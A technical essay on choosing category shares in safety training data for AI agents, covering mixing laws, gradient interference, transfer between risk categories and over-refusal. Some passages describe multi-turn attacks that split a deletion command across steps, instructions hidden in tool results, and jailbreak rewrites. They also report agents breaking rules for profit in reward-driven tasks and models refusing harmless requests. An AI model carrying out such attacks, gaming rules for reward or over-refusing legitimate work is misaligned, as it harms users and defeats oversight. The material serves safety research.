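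Their safety score averages ToxiGen, which covers toxic language, and TruthfulQA, which covers false claims. Neither benchmark involves harmful requests or tool use. The results therefore show that loss can poorly predict performance on a safety benchmark, but they don't show how well it predicts an agent's behavior.

With agents, the link is probably weaker still, because a dangerous choice may take up only a tiny part of a long trajectory. Suppose the safe demonstration in the carbon monoxide scenario has 2,000 tokens, and a single token determines whether the alarm stays on. If the agent's probability of choosing correctly falls from 90% to 40%, the loss on that token rises by 0.81, but the average loss rises by only 0.0004. A modest improvement in predicting the demonstration's wording could lower the average by 0.01, which is 25 times the size of that rise.

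One remedy is to measure the loss only at the decision. The developer could compare the probabilities of the safe and unsafe tool calls at that point in the trajectory. This takes little compute, but it tests only one decision in a prepared situation. The agent might never reach that situation on its own, or it might cause harm in a different way.

Running the agent on test scenarios is more reliable than using loss. A regression can predict the unsafe rate from a mixture just as it predicts perplexity. RegMix and data mixing laws can use this approach because they need only one set of results per proxy run. It would be difficult to use with DoReMi, which needs a measurement at nearly every training step.

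### Whether small models rank mixtures correctly

A proxy run doesn't have to predict the exact score of a larger model, only which mixtures are better. Chen, Murray and colleagues tested this by training small models and models with a billion parameters on the same mixtures. The rankings agreed closely when the small models had at least 15 million parameters, with a correlation of about 0.9. At a million parameters the correlation was 0.73, which they consider unreliable. (RegMix's public code, they note, actually trains models closer to 15 million parameters.)

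They measured how well a model predicted the correct answers to questions about mathematics, code and common sense. A model with 15 million parameters can be somewhat better or worse at that, but it can't operate an email account. It would fail nearly every agent scenario without doing anything dangerous, so its unsafe rate would be useless for judging the mixture.

Fine-tuning adds another difficulty, because the small proxy model and the large model may have been pretrained differently. Li, Liu and Xing therefore doubt that mixture weights found on a proxy model carry over between arbitrary models, although they saw similar patterns among models from the same family. In their experiments, the best mixture also changed with the amount of training data. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) argues that the original data mixing law can't extrapolate to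 larger models without an extra term.

Differences in over-refusal could also make a small proxy model misleading. After the same kind of training, Gupta and colleagues' smaller chat model refused far more harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones than their larger model did. A developer who tuned the mixture on the smaller model would probably add more harmless data than the larger model needs, which might make the larger model easier to attack.

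The safest proxy is the target model itself, fine-tuned on fewer scenarios. If that is too expensive, the developer could use the smallest model in the same family that can complete the test tasks. Before relying on it, they should train the target model on about five of the same mixtures, including some that did well and some that did badly, and compare how the two models rank them. With five mixtures, a proxy with no predictive value would match the target model's ranking exactly only once in 120 times.

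### Small categories in short proxy runs

Pretraining methods generally assume that every domain has as much data as the optimizer wants. Chen, Murray and colleagues add a limit,

$$p_j \leq \frac{k N_j}{R}$$

where $N_j$ is the amount of data in domain $j$, $R$ is the total amount used in training, and $k$ is the maximum number of times each piece may appear. For the 100 physical safety scenarios in a run of 10,000 draws, a limit of four uses caps the category at 4%. The optimizer could then choose only between 0% and 4%, and most of the question would be settled before the first proxy run.

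The limit $k$ has to come from other evidence, such as the fine-tuning experiments on repetition discussed earlier, which were more favorable to repetition than the pretraining results were. With $k = 20$, physical safety could make up as much as 20% of the draws, but with $k = 4$ the developer would need 500 scenarios to reach that share.

Short proxy runs can also hide the damage from repetition. If physical safety has 100 scenarios and gets 20% of the draws, the agent sees each scenario twice in a proxy run of 1,000 draws and 20 times in a full run of 10,000. A 20% share might work well in the proxy run but lead the agent to memorize the scenarios in the full run and do worse on new ones.

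When Li, Liu and Xing applied their method to Tulu 3, it raised the share of precise instruction following data from 2.05% to 15.63%, so they had to repeat that data many times. Llama-3.1-70B's perplexity on held-out data from the domain improved, but its IFEval score dropped by 14 points, and they suspect overfitting.

A developer could make a proxy run repeat each scenario as often as the full run does by shrinking the scenario pool in proportion to the number of draws. A proxy run with a tenth of the draws would use 10 physical safety scenarios instead of 100. But the result would depend heavily on which 10 were chosen, so each mixture would need several runs with different selections.

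### The cost of precise scores

Even when a proxy is valid, its scores may be too noisy to use. If an agent has a true unsafe rate of 10% and the developer tests it on 200 scenarios, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{200}} \approx 0.021$$

or about 2 percentage points. The measured difference between two mixtures has a standard error of about 3 points if each is tested on its own set of scenarios. Using the same scenarios for both usually reduces this. Cutting the standard error of a single rate to 1 point would take 900 scenarios.

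The measurement noise matters most when the developer picks the best-scoring mixture, just as it does when picking the worst-scoring category. If 33 mixtures all have a true unsafe rate of 10% in some category, the lowest measured rate among them will typically be around 6%.

Fitting a function to all the runs averages out some of the noise, but functions with more coefficients need more runs. A quadratic model has a coefficient for each category and one for each pair of categories. With ten categories, that is 55 coefficients (10 + 45) for every outcome it predicts. The exponential formula doesn't model each pair separately and has only 11 free coefficients.

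For a linear regression with $q$ coefficients and $K$ runs, the average standard error of the fitted values is roughly the error of a single measurement times $\sqrt{q/K}$. The figures below apply this rule to ten categories with 200 test scenarios each, assuming the exponential formula is approximately linear.

| Model | Coefficients | Proxy runs | Agent attempts for testing | Typical error in a fitted unsafe rate |
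|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, minimum | 55 | 55 | 110,000 | 2.1 points |
| Quadratic, twice the minimum | 55 | 110 | 220,000 | 1.5 points |
| Exponential, three times the minimum | 11 | 33 | 66,000 | 1.2 points |

These errors don't include variation between training runs with different random seeds, the chance that the formula is wrong, or the tests for over-refusal. Agent attempts are slow to run and judge, so testing could easily take more resources than training the proxies.

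### A smaller design

A developer can reduce the compute needed by optimizing fewer shares. Suppose the ten risk categories fall into three groups: four categories concern leaked information, three concern damage to systems or accounts, and three concern harm to people. Harmless tasks form a fourth group. The developer fixes the categories' relative shares within each risk group in advance, for example with power-law sampling, and then optimizes only the shares of the four groups.

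The exponential formula then has five free coefficients per outcome, and Chen, Murray and colleagues' rule gives 15 proxy runs. Training on the current mixture again with three more random seeds would show how much results vary by chance. All 18 models take the same test of 200 dangerous scenarios per category and 500 harmless tasks that resemble them, for a total of 45,000 attempts. Each group has 600 to 800 dangerous scenarios, so an unsafe rate near 10% has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.2 percentage points.

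The developer fits one formula for the unsafe rate $\hat{U}_g$ of each dangerous group and another for the rate of over-refusal $\hat{O}$, then solves

$$\min_p \sum_g w_g\, \hat{U}_g(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_g \geq m_g, \quad \hat{O}(p) \leq o$$

The weights $w_g$ express how serious failures in each group are, $m_g$ is a minimum share, and $o$ is the highest acceptable rate of over-refusal. The repetition limit should apply to every category separately, because a group can have plenty of scenarios while one of its categories has only 100.

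The minimum shares protect a group from errors in the fit. Without them, the optimizer could remove a group from training because its measured unsafe rate was low by chance in a few runs. The limit on over-refusal stops the optimizer from making the agent safe by making it refuse everything. Since $\hat{O}$ is an estimate, the developer should leave a margin. A rate of 5% measured on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1 point, so a developer who can't accept more than 5% should aim for about 3%.

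When categories are grouped, the optimizer uses only each group's average, so it can't direct extra training to a single weak category. The developer should therefore still report every category separately and move a category with a large, repeatable weakness into its own group.

The final test should compare the optimized mixture with equal shares and plain power-law sampling, using full training runs, several seeds for each mixture, and new test scenarios. If the optimized mixture doesn't clearly beat both, a simpler one is the better choice, because the developer can recalculate it with almost no compute whenever the pool changes.

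If the optimized mixture does perform better, the developer may not have to recalculate every share when the pool changes. Chen, Murray and colleagues changed their set of domains five times, ending with 64. After each change, they kept the relative shares of the unaffected domains and recalculated only the rest. This took 74% fewer proxy runs than recalculating everything and kept 95% of the improvement over the data's original proportions. They found that it works best when the old and new domains affect different tasks. A new payment fraud category might have little effect on medical advice scenarios, but it could overlap heavily with existing categories about stolen passwords. The developer would then need to recalculate the shares of those categories too.

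## Effects of strengthening one category on the others

Giving every category in the invented pool an equal share strengthens physical safety, but it cuts privacy leakage from 5,000 to 2,000 of every 10,000 draws. A previously strong category can lose from this in three ways:

| Cost | What happens | How it shows up | Likely fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | The agent trains on fewer privacy scenarios | More privacy leaks | Restore the lost draws |
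| Interference | Updates from physical safety scenarios undo what the agent learned about privacy | More privacy leaks, even if privacy keeps all 5,000 draws | Change the new scenarios or reduce the conflict |
| Over-refusal | The agent declines harmless tasks that involve personal data | Fewer completed tasks, with no increase in leaks | Add harmless examples |

How much dilution raises a category's unsafe rate depends on how much the agent was still learning from the lost training scenarios. Suppose the unsafe rate for privacy is 10% with 5,000 training scenarios and follows the power law from the discussion of target shares, falling as $n^{-b}$ with the number of scenarios $n$. Cutting $n$ to 2,000 would raise the rate to 12.6% if $b = 0.25$ and to 25% if $b = 1$.

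### How a step on one category changes the loss on another

Suppose the software takes one training step on category $i$. The parameters move from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_i$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on category $i$. For a small step, the loss on another category $j$ changes by roughly its own gradient times that movement:

$$L_j(\theta - \eta g_i) - L_j(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j$$

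If the gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$ point in broadly the same direction, their dot product $g_i \cdot g_j$ is positive, and a step on $i$ also lowers the loss on $j$. If they are at right angles, the dot product is zero and the step has no first-order effect on $j$. If the dot product is negative, the step raises the loss on $j$, which is called interference.

In a mixture with weights $p_i$, the expected change in $L_j$ is $-\eta \sum_i p_i\, g_i \cdot g_j$. If the developer moves a small share $\delta$ of the weight from $j$ to $i$, the loss on $j$ ends each step higher than it would have been by

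$$\eta\,\delta\left(\|g_j\|^2 - g_i \cdot g_j\right)$$

Category $j$ can therefore improve less even when training on $i$ helps it, if its own data would have helped more. Suppose the privacy gradient has a squared norm $\|g_j\|^2$ of 1 and a dot product of 0.6 with the physical safety gradient. A physical safety draw then improves privacy 60% as much as a privacy draw does, so each replacement loses 40% of the improvement. If the dot product is −0.2, each replacement loses all of that improvement and also makes privacy worse by 20% of the same amount.

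The rule is an approximation. Steps that are safe under the rule can still add up to a bad result because the gradients change during training, and a large step can raise the loss on $j$ even when the gradients are at right angles. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) similarly divides the damage that a step of safety training does to a model's reasoning into two parts. The part caused by conflict between the safety and reasoning gradients is proportional to the learning rate, and the rest depends on the square of the learning rate.

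Avoiding gradient conflict may not be enough to protect what a model has already learned. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers fine-tuned safety-trained models on small sets of harmless examples. For one model, attack success rose from 0% to 83.0% after training on 100 random examples, and to 54.2% with 100 examples chosen because their gradients conflicted little with safety. Even with the selected examples, the model lost much of its safety through what the researchers call generic drift.

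A single dot product can also hide conflict in one part of a model. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) found that when safety training reduced a model's general ability, most of the reduction came from changes to a small group of attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. Skipping those heads during training preserved more of the model's general ability without making it less safe. Two risk categories could similarly agree across most of a model but conflict strongly in a few heads.

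### The transfer matrix

A transfer matrix records these effects on behavior instead of loss. The developer trains a baseline agent, then trains one more agent for each category, adding extra scenarios from that category alone. If $U_j$ is the unsafe rate on category $j$, each entry is

$$T_{ij} = U_j(\text{baseline}) - U_j(\text{baseline with extra data from } i)$$

A positive entry means extra data from category $i$ made the agent safer on category $j$. The diagonal gives each category's effect on itself, and the other entries give transfer or interference. The matrix can be asymmetric even though the gradient rule is symmetric, because categories start with different unsafe rates and a full training run involves many steps.

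Ten categories would require 11 agents and give 100 entries. As in the earlier comparison of two mixtures, 200 test scenarios per category would give each entry a standard error of about three percentage points. Even if no category affected any other, about four of the 90 off-diagonal entries would be more than two standard errors from zero. A surprising entry should therefore be confirmed with a second training run and new test scenarios before anyone acts on it.

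Researchers have built similar tables for chat models without varying the training mixture. *$C$-$\Delta\Theta$* (2026) edited the weights of Llama and Gemma models to strengthen refusal in one of five categories (crime, hate, health, legal and sexual), then measured refusals in the others. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) instead removed the internal directions associated with one category and measured how this changed the model's tendency to refuse requests in other categories.

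A model that refuses more fraud requests after safety training on hate speech may have learned to recognize fraud, or it may just refuse more often in general. The developer can tell which by building a second matrix that records over-refusal on harmless tasks instead of the unsafe rate.

### Three training runs that separate dilution from interference

A much smaller experiment can explain why privacy got worse. It uses a baseline, a reweighted version with the same number of draws, and a version that adds scenarios without taking any away:

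| Version | Privacy leakage | Financial harm | System damage | Misinformation | Physical safety | Total draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Reweighted | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Added data | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 13,500 |

The reweighted and added-data versions should use the same scenarios for the three smaller categories, including the same new or repeated physical safety scenarios, so that they differ only in how much privacy and financial data they include. Comparing the added-data version with the baseline shows how extra training on the other categories affects privacy performance. Comparing the added-data version with the reweighted version shows how much training on fewer privacy and financial examples hurts performance.

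| Privacy unsafe rate: baseline | Reweighted | Added data | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 10% | Dilution raises the rate by 4 points |
| 10% | 14% | 14% | Interference raises the rate by 4 points |
| 10% | 14% | 12% | Dilution and interference each add 2 points |
| 10% | 12% | 8% | Other categories help by 2 points, but dilution costs 4 |

In the last case, training on each category improves performance on the others, even though reweighting makes privacy performance worse. A developer who compared only the baseline and the reweighted version would probably conclude, wrongly, that physical safety training harms privacy performance.

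The added-data version trains for 35% longer, which could change the result on its own. This can be checked with a fourth run that adds 3,500 ordinary tasks with no obvious safety content to the baseline. All the runs should use the same learning-rate schedule, stretched to fit each run's length.

Detecting changes of a few percentage points takes a large test. If unsafe rates are near 10%, measuring the difference between two versions with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 1,800 privacy test scenarios per version, though usually fewer are needed if every version gets the same scenarios. The developer should also run harmless tasks from every category, since over-refusal could make all of these unsafe rates look better.

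### Shared refusal and separate dangers

There is a good argument that safety training in one risk category should carry over to many others. Many dangerous situations call for the same responses, such as declining a request, checking with the user or ignoring an instruction from an untrusted source. An agent that learns one of these responses in privacy scenarios shouldn't have to learn it again for financial harm.

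Studies of chat models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, provide some support. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that the direction associated with refusal was very similar across risk categories. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) fitted a simple classifier to a Llama model's activations and adapted it to another model, Falcon-Mamba, leaving out one of 14 harm categories at a time. The classifier still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the missing category almost perfectly, while a deliberately scrambled version did no better than chance.

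That result concerns recognizing harm, and those harmful and harmless prompts were easy to tell apart. An agent can recognize a danger and still act unsafely, so the fact that a classifier transfers doesn't show that safety training would too.

An agent can't avoid a danger it doesn't recognize, which is the argument for category-specific learning. In the chat models studied in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the directions associated with recognizing harm differed more between categories than the refusal directions did. If agents work similarly, training on physical safety could make them more likely to refuse in every category without making them much better at recognizing privacy risks, so over-refusal could spread to other categories along with safety.

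Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, tried to separate the shared part of a harm signal from the category-specific part. They wrote 100 pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts for each of 11 categories. One pair contrasted copying a coworker's private files from a shared computer with backing up one's own. For each category $c$, the average difference in activations gave a harm direction $v_c$. Pairs from all the categories together gave a general direction $v_g$. They then removed the shared part:

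$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\hat{v}_g$$

Here $\hat{v}_g$ is $v_g$ scaled to length 1, and $\tilde{v}_c$ is the category-specific remainder. This remainder was added to three chat models' activations while each model judged whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. If the remainder represented only the topic, the models should have kept answering no.

The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence made the models much more likely to classify harmless instructions as harmful. Those for privacy, physical harm, child abuse and illegal activity had smaller effects, and those for fraud, malware, economic harm and the other categories had little or no effect. The order of the categories was very similar across the three models, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

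Larger increases in recognizing harm didn't always come with more refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the hate remainder raised harmful judgments by 60.6 percentage points, but the model refused only 1.0% of harmless requests that it had previously answered. Adding the illegal-activity remainder raised harmful judgments by 5.1 points but led the model to refuse 7.1% of those requests.

Park and colleagues also found that adding a category's remainder usually strengthened the general harm signal in later layers, even though the two were at right angles where the remainder was added, so the category-specific and shared parts interact. These experiments changed activations temporarily and didn't train the models, so they show how two categories could affect each other but not how much training on one would affect the other.

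### Chat models tested on unseen types of harm

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, trained models on some categories of harmful requests and tested whether the effects transferred to others. Their Egida dataset contains 2,949 harmful requests on 27 topics. They combined the topics into nine groups and rewrote the requests with various jailbreak techniques. They trained four chat models with DPO on six groups, including cybercrime, violent crime and hate, and tested them on the other three (health, non-violent crime, and illegal weapons and substances). The test also used different jailbreak techniques from those in training.

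Training reduced attack success by 10–30% on topics and attacks outside the training data. Adding examples helped more than adding topics. For most models, the first 2,000 examples produced most of the gain.

However, the models had already had safety training, which may have covered the topics meant to be unseen. Some test topics were also close to training topics, as biological weapons are to bioterrorism. Because the topics and jailbreak techniques changed together, the models may mainly have learned to resist jailbreaks. Measuring the effect of leaving a topic out would have required a comparison model trained on the same number of examples with that topic included.

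*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found less transfer between categories. It fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics mixed with harmful examples, while using separate safety examples to preserve the model's safety. Safety examples about one type of harm usually brought attack success close to zero for that type, but didn't always protect the model against others. Those based on general safety principles worked across illegal activity, malware, fraud and privacy. A developer may therefore get more transfer by changing what the safety examples teach than by changing how many come from each category.

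Wu and colleagues' *TRIDENT* experiment, described earlier, also found that a chat model trained on two types of harm was less safe on the others than one trained on all 14.

*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) also held out privacy, but from the training data of a reference model used to find unsafe parts of a fine-tuning dataset. The reference model was trained on other harmful examples, and the method still preserved safety much better than ordinary fine-tuning on data containing harmful privacy examples. This shows that a filter can transfer to an unseen category, but the chat model didn't have to generalize from one category to another.

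Training on other risk categories may do little to improve how models handle copyright requests. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) excluded these requests from its HarmBench tests because even the study's reference models did badly on them. The researchers suspect that their training data had too few good copyright examples. But larger models with full safety training also did badly, so the category may be unusually hard or ambiguous.

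An older experiment shows that the most relevant data isn't always the most useful. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) divided harmful prompts in the Aya Red-teaming dataset into "global" and "local" ones. People in most places would recognize a global harm, such as a request for help with suicide. Recognizing a local harm requires cultural knowledge, as with a question suggesting that the Badjao, an Indigenous group in the Philippines, shouldn't go to school.

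The experiment used an 8-billion-parameter chat model trained on global examples, local examples or both, with safety data making up about 15% of the mixture. The table shows results after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, averaged over six languages. The figures before training are calculated from the reported reductions.

| Safety examples | Harmful responses to local prompts | Harmful responses to global prompts |
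|---|---|---|
| Before training | About 26% | About 36% |
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Global and local | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on local examples reduced harmful responses to global prompts by 77.8%, while training on global examples reduced them by 66.2%. Combining the two sets did worse on both tests than using local examples alone. Interference could explain this, but so could dilution, because the comparison doesn't clearly hold the number of local examples fixed.

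The pattern was much weaker after supervised fine-tuning alone. Models trained on both local and global examples responded harmfully to 10.5% of local prompts, slightly less than the 10.9% for models trained only on local examples. Local and global prompts each cover many types of danger, so the experiment measures transfer between levels of cultural specificity more than between risk categories.

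Leaving out one risk category at a time and retraining would give clearer evidence. A brief search found no experiment that did this with an agent.

### Agents tested on new tools and rules

Safety training for agents has transferred well to new tools. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* trained a small safety component on 55 filesystem tasks and left the underlying agent unchanged. In these tasks, an attacker spreads a harmful request over several turns so that each step looks fairly innocent. In one example, the attacker asks the agent to write functions that return parts of a deletion command, and later asks it to run them together.

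Attack success fell from 41.0–63.4% to 0.0–6.8%, depending on the model, on 295 tasks in eight other tool domains, including databases, shopping sites and a code-hosting service. The component also caused no unnecessary refusals on 50 harmless tasks, but with so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

The gain was much smaller on AgentDojo, where the attacker instead hides instructions in tool results. Attack success against Qwen3.5-9B fell from 20.7% to 13.1%. The component seems to have learned mainly to recognize harmful requests spread over several turns, a skill that transfers more easily to new tools than to threats from a new source.

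In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) tested transfer between task mechanisms, which are sets of rules for what an agent may do and how it earns a reward. In the Validation tasks, an agent repairs software and must publish evidence that the current version passed its checks, but it can earn more by breaking the rules about evidence. In the Allocation tasks, the agent must stay within an authorized resource limit, although the tools let it exceed that limit.

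Shen trained two versions of Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO, using only Validation tasks. One earned a reward for task performance alone, and the other lost a point for any rule violation. A violation is profitable if it earns more than any strategy within the rules could. On new Allocation tasks, the version trained only for performance committed profitable violations in 45.2% of attempts, compared with 27.4% for the version with the penalty.

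With 62 attempts per version, the gap is only about twice its standard error, and some attempts shared the same task. The comparison agent was also trained to maximize reward without regard to the rules, which may have raised its violations on Allocation. The gap therefore doesn't show how much safer the second agent is than the original model.

Safety also transferred in the other direction. Shen trained agents on Allocation and a similar task involving limited external requests, then tested them on workflows where the evidence rules changed partway through. The agent trained with the penalty finished 89.1% of these workflows without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained only for performance. Both completed all the required work, so the safer agent didn't score higher by doing less.

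Another of Shen's experiments suggests that dilution may partly delay learning rather than prevent it. After the same overall amount of training, the agent's rate of profitable violations on one task type was 18.8% when only 25% of training tasks rewarded violations and 81.3% when all of them did. With further training, the rate for the 25% mixture reached 97.9%. Safe behavior might not follow the same pattern, but a developer who sees dilution could try training for longer before changing the shares again.

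Tool domains and task mechanisms are not harm categories. Deleting files and deleting database records are both system damage, so an agent can carry safe behavior from one tool to the other within a single category. Likewise, an agent that learns to respect a resource limit after training on evidence rules provides little evidence about whether privacy training would prevent physical harm.

### Removing conflict between gradients

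If the three-run experiment finds interference, a developer can try changing the gradients directly. Researchers have developed several such methods to stop ordinary fine-tuning from damaging safety. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares the gradient of the user's task with a safety gradient. If their dot product is negative, it removes the part of the task gradient that opposes safety:

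$$g'_{\text{task}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

The two gradients are then at right angles, so a small step on the task no longer harms safety, but a step on safety can still harm the task. This asymmetry is reasonable if safety comes first, but harder to justify when both objectives are safety categories.

Suppose, for example, that the privacy gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the physical safety gradient is $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Each has length 1, and their dot product is −0.6. The table shows how much each loss falls, in units of the learning rate, after a step along their sum.

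| Method | Improvement in privacy | Improvement in physical safety |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Correct the privacy gradient | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Correct the physical safety gradient | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Choose which to correct at random | 0.52 on average | 0.52 on average |

*NeuronGuard* (2026) randomly chooses which gradient to correct, so neither objective always gets priority. Its objectives are safety and a user's task, but it is probably the easiest of these methods to adapt to a pair of risk categories.

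Other methods protect a model's abilities from safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) removes the parts of each safety gradient that fall within a set of directions associated with general ability. *SAVeR$^2$* protects reasoning in a similar way, but notes that this can remove much of the safety gradient when the two conflict strongly, so it selects reasoning examples that conflict less with safety. A developer could likewise replace a few physical safety scenarios that cause strong conflicts, which might be simpler than correcting gradients throughout training.

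When two risk categories produce conflicting gradients, developers should read the scenarios involved before removing the conflict mathematically. Suppose the privacy demonstrations teach an agent never to share someone's location, while a physical safety demonstration has it send a missing person's location to the emergency services. The gradients may conflict because the privacy rule needs an exception. Removing the conflict wouldn't teach the agent when that exception applies.

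These methods are also harder to use with many small categories. Five categories form ten pairs, and a batch of 32 split equally contains only about six scenarios per category. With so few scenarios, the estimated sign of the dot product between two categories' gradients could easily be wrong. Gradient correction also can't compensate for sampling a category less often, so the developer should first establish that interference is the problem.

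### More safety data and over-refusal

Restoring the lost draws and removing interference can still leave an agent too cautious. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Equilibrate RLHF* that adding more safety data eventually made chat models "over safe". They give the example of acetaminophen, a common painkiller, and acetomorphine, another name for heroin. A model that refuses questions about both may have learned to react to a suspicious word without learning which substance is dangerous.

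They mixed different amounts of safety data with about 260,000 general examples. The table compares ordinary DPO, using 20,000 or 60,000 safety examples, with their method, using 14,000. The safety score is the share of safe responses to 10,000 difficult requests from a search app.

| Model and measure | Before training | DPO, 20,000 | DPO, 60,000 | Their method, 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, safety | 53.8% | 70.9% | 77.6% | 90.2% |
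| Llama-3-8B, helpfulness | 67.3% | 67.3% | 59.8% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2-7B, safety | 54.5% | 69.9% | 76.6% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2-7B, helpfulness | 79.5% | 79.3% | 71.0% | 80.4% |

Increasing the number of safety examples from 20,000 to 60,000 made both models safer but lowered their helpfulness scores by seven or eight points. Those scores average tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, and don't directly measure refusals of harmless requests. The decline is consistent with over-refusal, but the models may also have lost some ability to answer.

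Tan and colleagues' method changes both the data mixture and the loss. The mixture has 10,000 examples with explicitly dangerous content, 3,000 with harmful intent but no explicit danger, and 1,000 with both. The loss focuses training on the parts of responses that matter most for safety. The table doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Another experiment held the number of harmful-intent examples fixed and added more examples with explicit danger. The model became safer on both types at first, but later improved only on explicit danger. Extra data for one category can therefore improve safety in others early on, but this transfer can stop while the model continues to become less helpful.

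The amount of data that causes over-refusal varies widely between models. After Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B on nearly 4,000 examples, it refused more than 20% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% and 70% of such requests on two tests after 50,000 examples, while Qwen-2.5-72B remained stable even after 100,000.

### Matched benign examples

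The most direct remedy is to add harmless scenarios that closely match the dangerous ones in each category. For financial harm, the developer might pair a payment to a fraudulent account with one to an approved supplier. The two scenarios should use the same tools, involve similar sums and have trajectories of similar length, so that the main difference is the fact that makes one dangerous. Otherwise, the agent could succeed just by refusing every large payment.

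Some of Shen's tests are closely matched pairs with the same task and possible rewards, but one version permits the agent to use more resources. In one pair, the agent trained with the penalty made 9 external requests under the strict limit and 17 when it had permission for more, and its score for completed work rose from 0.708 to 1.000. Across all the pairs, this agent was both safer than the original model and more likely to use the permissions it had. It broke rules under the strict limit 8.3% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the original model, and made lawful use of the extra permission 93.8% of the time, compared with 68.8%.

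Matched examples can bring back the dilution they are meant to help with. If every dangerous scenario in an equal-share run of 10,000 draws gets a harmless partner, each category has 1,000 dangerous draws instead of 2,000. Keeping all the dangerous draws would double the run's length. The developer can use fewer partners, but should choose the number by testing for both unsafe behavior and over-refusal.

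Gupta and colleagues found that jailbreak training can make a model easier to attack when harmless prompts that resemble attacks are added to it. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues go further and advise against mixing safe requests into safety training, although the experiments in their main text don't compare training with and without such requests. Their advice may suit a developer who cares only about resisting attacks, but it is hard to apply to an agent that has to make payments or handle medical records.

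Label quality matters as much for harmless scenarios as for dangerous ones. If an attacker added a supposedly approved supplier to the system, the matched harmless example teaches the agent to pay the attacker. Some pairs have no clear answer, as when a manager asks for an employee's medical records without giving a reason. Labeling such a request "harmless" would hide a disagreement about policy.

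Even good examples of harmless tasks cover only the tasks someone thought to include. An agent might learn to pay approved suppliers but still refuse unusual, legitimate refunds. Strengthening one category can also make the agent more cautious in others, especially if its refusals across categories come from the same general tendency. If the agent starts declining legitimate refunds after extra physical safety training, the developer should add such refunds to the financial scenarios, even though financial harm's share of the training data hasn't increased.
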